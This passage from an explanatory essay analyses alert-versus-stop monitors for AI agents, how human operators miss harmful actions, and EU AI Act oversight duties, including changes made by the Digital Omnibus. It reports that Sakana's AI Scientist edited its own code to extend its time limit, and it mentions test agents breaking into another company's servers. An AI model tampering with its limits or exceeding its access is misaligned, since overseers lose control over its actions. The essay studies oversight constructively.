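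These results assume that the automatic stop always arrives in time. If it arrives in time for only a share t of harmful actions, (t − r) replaces (1 − r) in the condition. In the original example, stopping is still better if t is above about 0.39. If a deletion takes two seconds and the stop takes 35 seconds, t is zero, and only a control that holds the action before it starts can help.

The comparison also assumes that people leave the automatic stop switched on. In the earlier example, it would interrupt harmless work about 100 times for every 10,000 actions. Including the one harmful action the monitor misses, the total loss over those 10,000 actions would be about 2,000 minutes with stopping, 7,500 with alerting and 10,000 with no monitor. Stopping would still lose less time than alerting unless more than about 69% of users got annoyed and turned the monitor off. That share is high but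 plausible, since 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or silenced prompts for shell commands.

Designers can give users less reason to turn the monitor off by making needless stops less disruptive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents that, like the one in ChatGPT and Codex, lets the user resume a paused session after a false alarm. A pause wastes little time when the user is nearby. But if the agent pauses over a false alarm at six in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning, the team loses a night's work, which may exceed the 72-minute break-even. Teams that leave agents running overnight therefore need someone available to check alerts and resume paused sessions.

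A monitor can also stop the agent for some kinds of action and only send an alert for others. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's research monitor either sends an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. Based on the figures above, a monitor should stop an agent that is about to destroy the only copy of something, while alerts make more sense for mistakes that are easy to repair. To decide which actions to stop, an organisation needs to know how often its monitor is wrong and how much harm each needless stop does. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many false alerts have led to interventions.

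## Who is responsible for seeing that alerts are acted on

The user is often the last person who could have stopped a harmful action, and so the easiest to blame. If Sam dismisses an alert and his agent keeps deleting a client's photographs, his employer will ask why. He may have dismissed it because of a decision that the employer or the agent's developer made months earlier.

In the invented example of 1,000 harmful actions, people stopped 287. The other 713 went ahead for different reasons.

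| Why nobody stopped the action | Number | Who could have made this less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed it | 100 | The developer |
| The alert reached nobody | 45 | Whoever set up delivery: the developer or the deploying organisation |
| Nobody noticed the alert | 171 | The developer (display), the organisation (workload), the user |
| The operator misjudged it | 205 | The developer (evidence in the alert), the organisation (training), the user |
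| The operator judged it correctly but didn't stop the action in time | 192 | The developer (stop control), the organisation (staffing and authority), the user |

In 145 of these cases, no operator received an alert. The user may have contributed to the other 568, but so did the developer, who decides what an alert contains and whether the agent waits for an answer. The organisation decides who receives alerts, how much other work those people have, and whether they may stop the agent.

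### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. It divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. (The Act's "operators" are businesses such as providers, deployers and importers, not the people who answer alerts.)

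According to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, a person using AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. If Sam works for a design studio, the studio is the deployer, and if he is self-employed, he is. If he is sorting holiday pictures at home, then under the Act he has no duties as a deployer and nobody is required to train him.

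Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, which are classified mainly by their purpose. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, monitor it and detect anomalies. The form must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Another law firm, DLA Piper, adds that overseers must be able to interpret the system's outputs, disregard or override them, and interrupt the system where necessary.

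Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming this bias in legislation. Awareness of the bias may not change what people do, however, as the spacecraft experiment showed with students who had only been warned that the aid could fail. A provider that merely put such a warning in the manual would do little to prevent over-reliance, and would probably fall short of Article 14, which requires a design that people can oversee effectively.

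Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Such authority would help the junior engineer who hesitates to stop an expensive run because nobody has told her she may. The organisations must also take measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use.

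Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader. It covers every provider and deployer, including a company whose staff use an ordinary coding agent.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others using AI on their behalf. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, changed this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, providers and deployers don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. They must still take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected.

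The European Parliament and Council said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They also required the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change is smaller than it may sound, because the old duty already allowed for what an organisation could reasonably do. But the new wording drops the old aim of a sufficient level of literacy. A company that runs a yearly online course could probably argue that it complies, even though such a course made no measurable difference to how often staff at UC San Diego Health fell for phishing. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers informed deployment and awareness of risks, but does not mention reading an alert or stopping a system.

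The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Duty | Systems covered | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | All AI systems in professional use | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with the new wording since 27 July 2026 |
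| Articles 14 and 26 | Systems for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | Certain regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 is the only one of the three in force until December 2027. Once Articles 14 and 26 apply, they will require more of the people they cover. A company can comply with Article 4 without bringing any particular employee up to a given standard, but it will break Article 26 if the person overseeing its recruitment system lacks the necessary competence.

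High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for years. But developers change agents often, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change.

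### Whether coding and browser agents are high-risk

An agent that repairs tests or clears out build files is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if certain EU laws require an outside safety assessment of it or of a product in which it is a safety component, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* includes human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring among its examples. General programming is not listed in Annex III. Articles 14 and 26 may therefore not cover a coding agent that could delete a company's customer database, even though they cover a simple program that ranks job applicants.

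Browser agents are harder to classify because developers promote them for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Under the draft, a browser agent advertised for all kinds of office work could be high-risk, even if most customers only use it to book flights. But the Commission issued the text for consultation in May 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

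Having a person approve each action doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a developer can't use it to avoid the category.

An organisation can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose. If an insurer sets up a general office agent to decide who gets health cover, the insurer may legally become the provider. It would then have to meet Article 14 itself, even though someone else built the agent. The Omnibus requires the original developer to help, including by explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, unless the developer has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A developer can therefore avoid both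 the high-risk category and the duty to help by excluding such uses, leaving the insurer to work out how its staff could understand and interrupt the agent.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's internal evaluations in July might qualify for this exclusion if the models had not yet been released. It is less clear how a regulator would treat a laboratory test whose agents broke into another company's servers.

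### Whether anyone has to answer an alert

Article 14 provides for the means to respond to alerts, and Article 26 provides for people who are able to respond. But none of the three articles sets a deadline for responding or requires that someone respond to every alert.

Article 26 also contains the closest thing to a duty to act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates and, in some circumstances, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The duty to inform and suspend arises when the deployer has reason to think that using the system may present a risk, and a single alert may not show that.

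Suppose a recruitment agent is about to reject an applicant because of a career gap, and a monitor alerts the recruiter that the gap was parental leave. The recruiter leaves the alert until the next morning, and the rejection goes out overnight. If he had the training, authority and time to act on the alert, it is hard to say that his employer broke any of the three articles over that one alert, though discrimination law might still apply. If the agent kept rejecting people for the same reason, the employer would have grounds to suspend the agent, and probably a duty to do so.

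A provider could go further and use its instructions for use to tell deployers, for example, to have someone on call at all hours and to answer severe alerts within ten minutes. Deployers would then have to take measures to comply. Sensible instructions could make a response more likely, but instructions that few customers had the staff to follow would mostly protect the provider, which could cite them after an accident.

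Different regulators may deal with the developer's side and the user company's side of such a failure. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for Codex. National authorities supervise most of the companies that use those systems. If a badly worded alert reached an overworked team, neither regulator would automatically be responsible for the whole problem.

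### Rules that people cannot follow

In 2022, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. The rules assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but people often can't. A government agency can then adopt a flawed system because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. When the system does harm, responsibility moves from those who chose it to the person meant to supervise it.

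The evidence on alerts supports the first part of this argument only under some conditions. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their routine prompts. But in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students who could quickly check alarms judged them well, even when most were false. People can therefore provide the oversight these rules assume when checking is quick and reliable, but with agents it rarely is. None of these experiments tests the second part, that such rules help flawed systems win acceptance, which is a claim about how institutions behave.

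Green proposes institutional oversight instead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as requiring the institution to justify and evaluate the system, and a democratic body to review and approve it. A private company has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, but it could still justify and evaluate the system by planting errors in a trial, measuring how many its staff caught, and keeping the agent away from serious work if they missed too many.

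The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming that person makes the technology and the organisation behind it look better than they should. Passi and Singh see the same risk for users of agents, who may be blamed for harm they were poorly placed to prevent.

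Alerts can add to this risk because they leave a record that somebody received a warning. In the earlier example of the two-second database deletion, the alert reached the user six seconds after the deletion began, and the user stopped the agent 75 seconds later. A manager who reads only the alert log will see that the user took more than a minute to respond, but not that the database was already gone four seconds before the alert arrived.

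A user is partly responsible for any harm that follows if they dismiss a clear alert unread when they have time to act and know how to stop the agent. Before blaming anyone, an investigator should find out whether the alert arrived before the harm, whether it contained enough evidence, and whether the user had the authority to stop the agent and a working control for doing so.

### Why a person should still be responsible

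The best argument for keeping some duty with people is that some questions about an agent's work depend on a person's intentions or values. Only Sam knows for certain whether he meant to delete the photographs. Other questions are about fairness. For example, an agent that schedules hospital shifts might give most of the nights to the one nurse who never complains. The schedule may cover every shift and break no rule, so a monitor might have nothing to flag, but a ward manager can see that it is unfair and has the authority to change it. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in their account of oversight, and note that people in many fields regard human oversight as perhaps the final safeguard against AI's risks.

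Accountability is a separate reason to make particular people responsible for alerts. Someone harmed by an agent needs a person who can explain the decision and put it right. A regulator can fine a company, but the company can respond to an alert only through its staff or the software they set up. When nobody in particular has that job, warnings can get lost, as happened after OpenAI first saw its agents' message board. Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations must designate people for oversight and train them.

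Dropping the human duty to oversee AI systems could also weaken developers' duties. Article 14 requires systems that people can understand and interrupt, on the assumption that somebody will oversee them. Without an overseer, a developer would have less reason to build a good stop control.

None of this makes human oversight sufficient. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, complains in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that too many people treat it as a panacea and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the system. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

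Green's criticism is strongest against duties that people must perform in seconds, but much human oversight can be slower. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from work on the whole system, such as checking results over weeks and then retraining or redesigning it. They add a compliance layer, in which staff enforce legal and contractual obligations. Sam may be unable to stop a deletion that takes two seconds. But if someone at his studio reviews a month of alerts and sees three such deletions, they have time to revoke the agent's permission to delete databases.

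### What developers and employers could do

In 2025, OpenAI promised users of its ChatGPT agent that they were "always in control", which made them the main safeguard. The same announcement advertised an agent that could handle complex tasks "from start to finish", which encourages people to leave it alone. OpenAI was franker with developers, warning in later documentation that a flag can come too late. Ordinary users should get that warning too, along with a list of the actions they can't undo.

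Employers can start by working out how much time alerts will take. If a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day and the monitor behaves as in the earlier example, it will send about 109 alerts. Checking them at five minutes each takes just over nine hours. An employee with one hour a day has 33 seconds per alert. The employer can hire more people, reduce the number of alerts, or choose a product that holds serious actions until somebody answers. Naming an overseer is not enough, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams often point to an organisational chart as their proof of oversight.

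The overseer also needs permission to stop the agent, preferably in writing and with a promise that nobody will punish a needless stop made in good faith. Tentative evidence suggests that practice with failures trains overseers better than general information does. Developers could make this easier by including a practice mode in which the agent misbehaves on disposable files.

Stop controls need testing, partly because an agent may interfere with them. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its automated researcher, The AI Scientist. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Developers should therefore enforce limits where the agent can't change them. OpenAI's staff didn't discover that an automatic stop didn't work until they needed it in September. Employers should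 stop a working agent on an ordinary weekday and check that its programs have ended and its passwords no longer work.

DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use the patterns to improve monitoring, training and the system's rules. For alerts, the record should show when each one arrived, when somebody opened it, what evidence they saw, what they decided and when the agent stopped. Somebody also has to work out afterwards which alerts were real.

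Suppose a company finds 40 real alerts in three months. Operators never opened 4 of them, wrongly dismissed 6, stopped the agent too late in 18 cases, and stopped it in time in 12. Better training in judgement might help with the 6 wrong dismissals. In the 18 late cases the operators had judged correctly, so the company would gain more from an agent that waits for an operator's answer before continuing.

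A company may not hold all the records it needs for this, especially if its alerts come without a transcript, as OpenAI's do for API customers. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations require independent review and access to the records relevant to an incident. It is better to negotiate that access before signing the contract, because after an accident the developer may have its own reasons to keep the records private.
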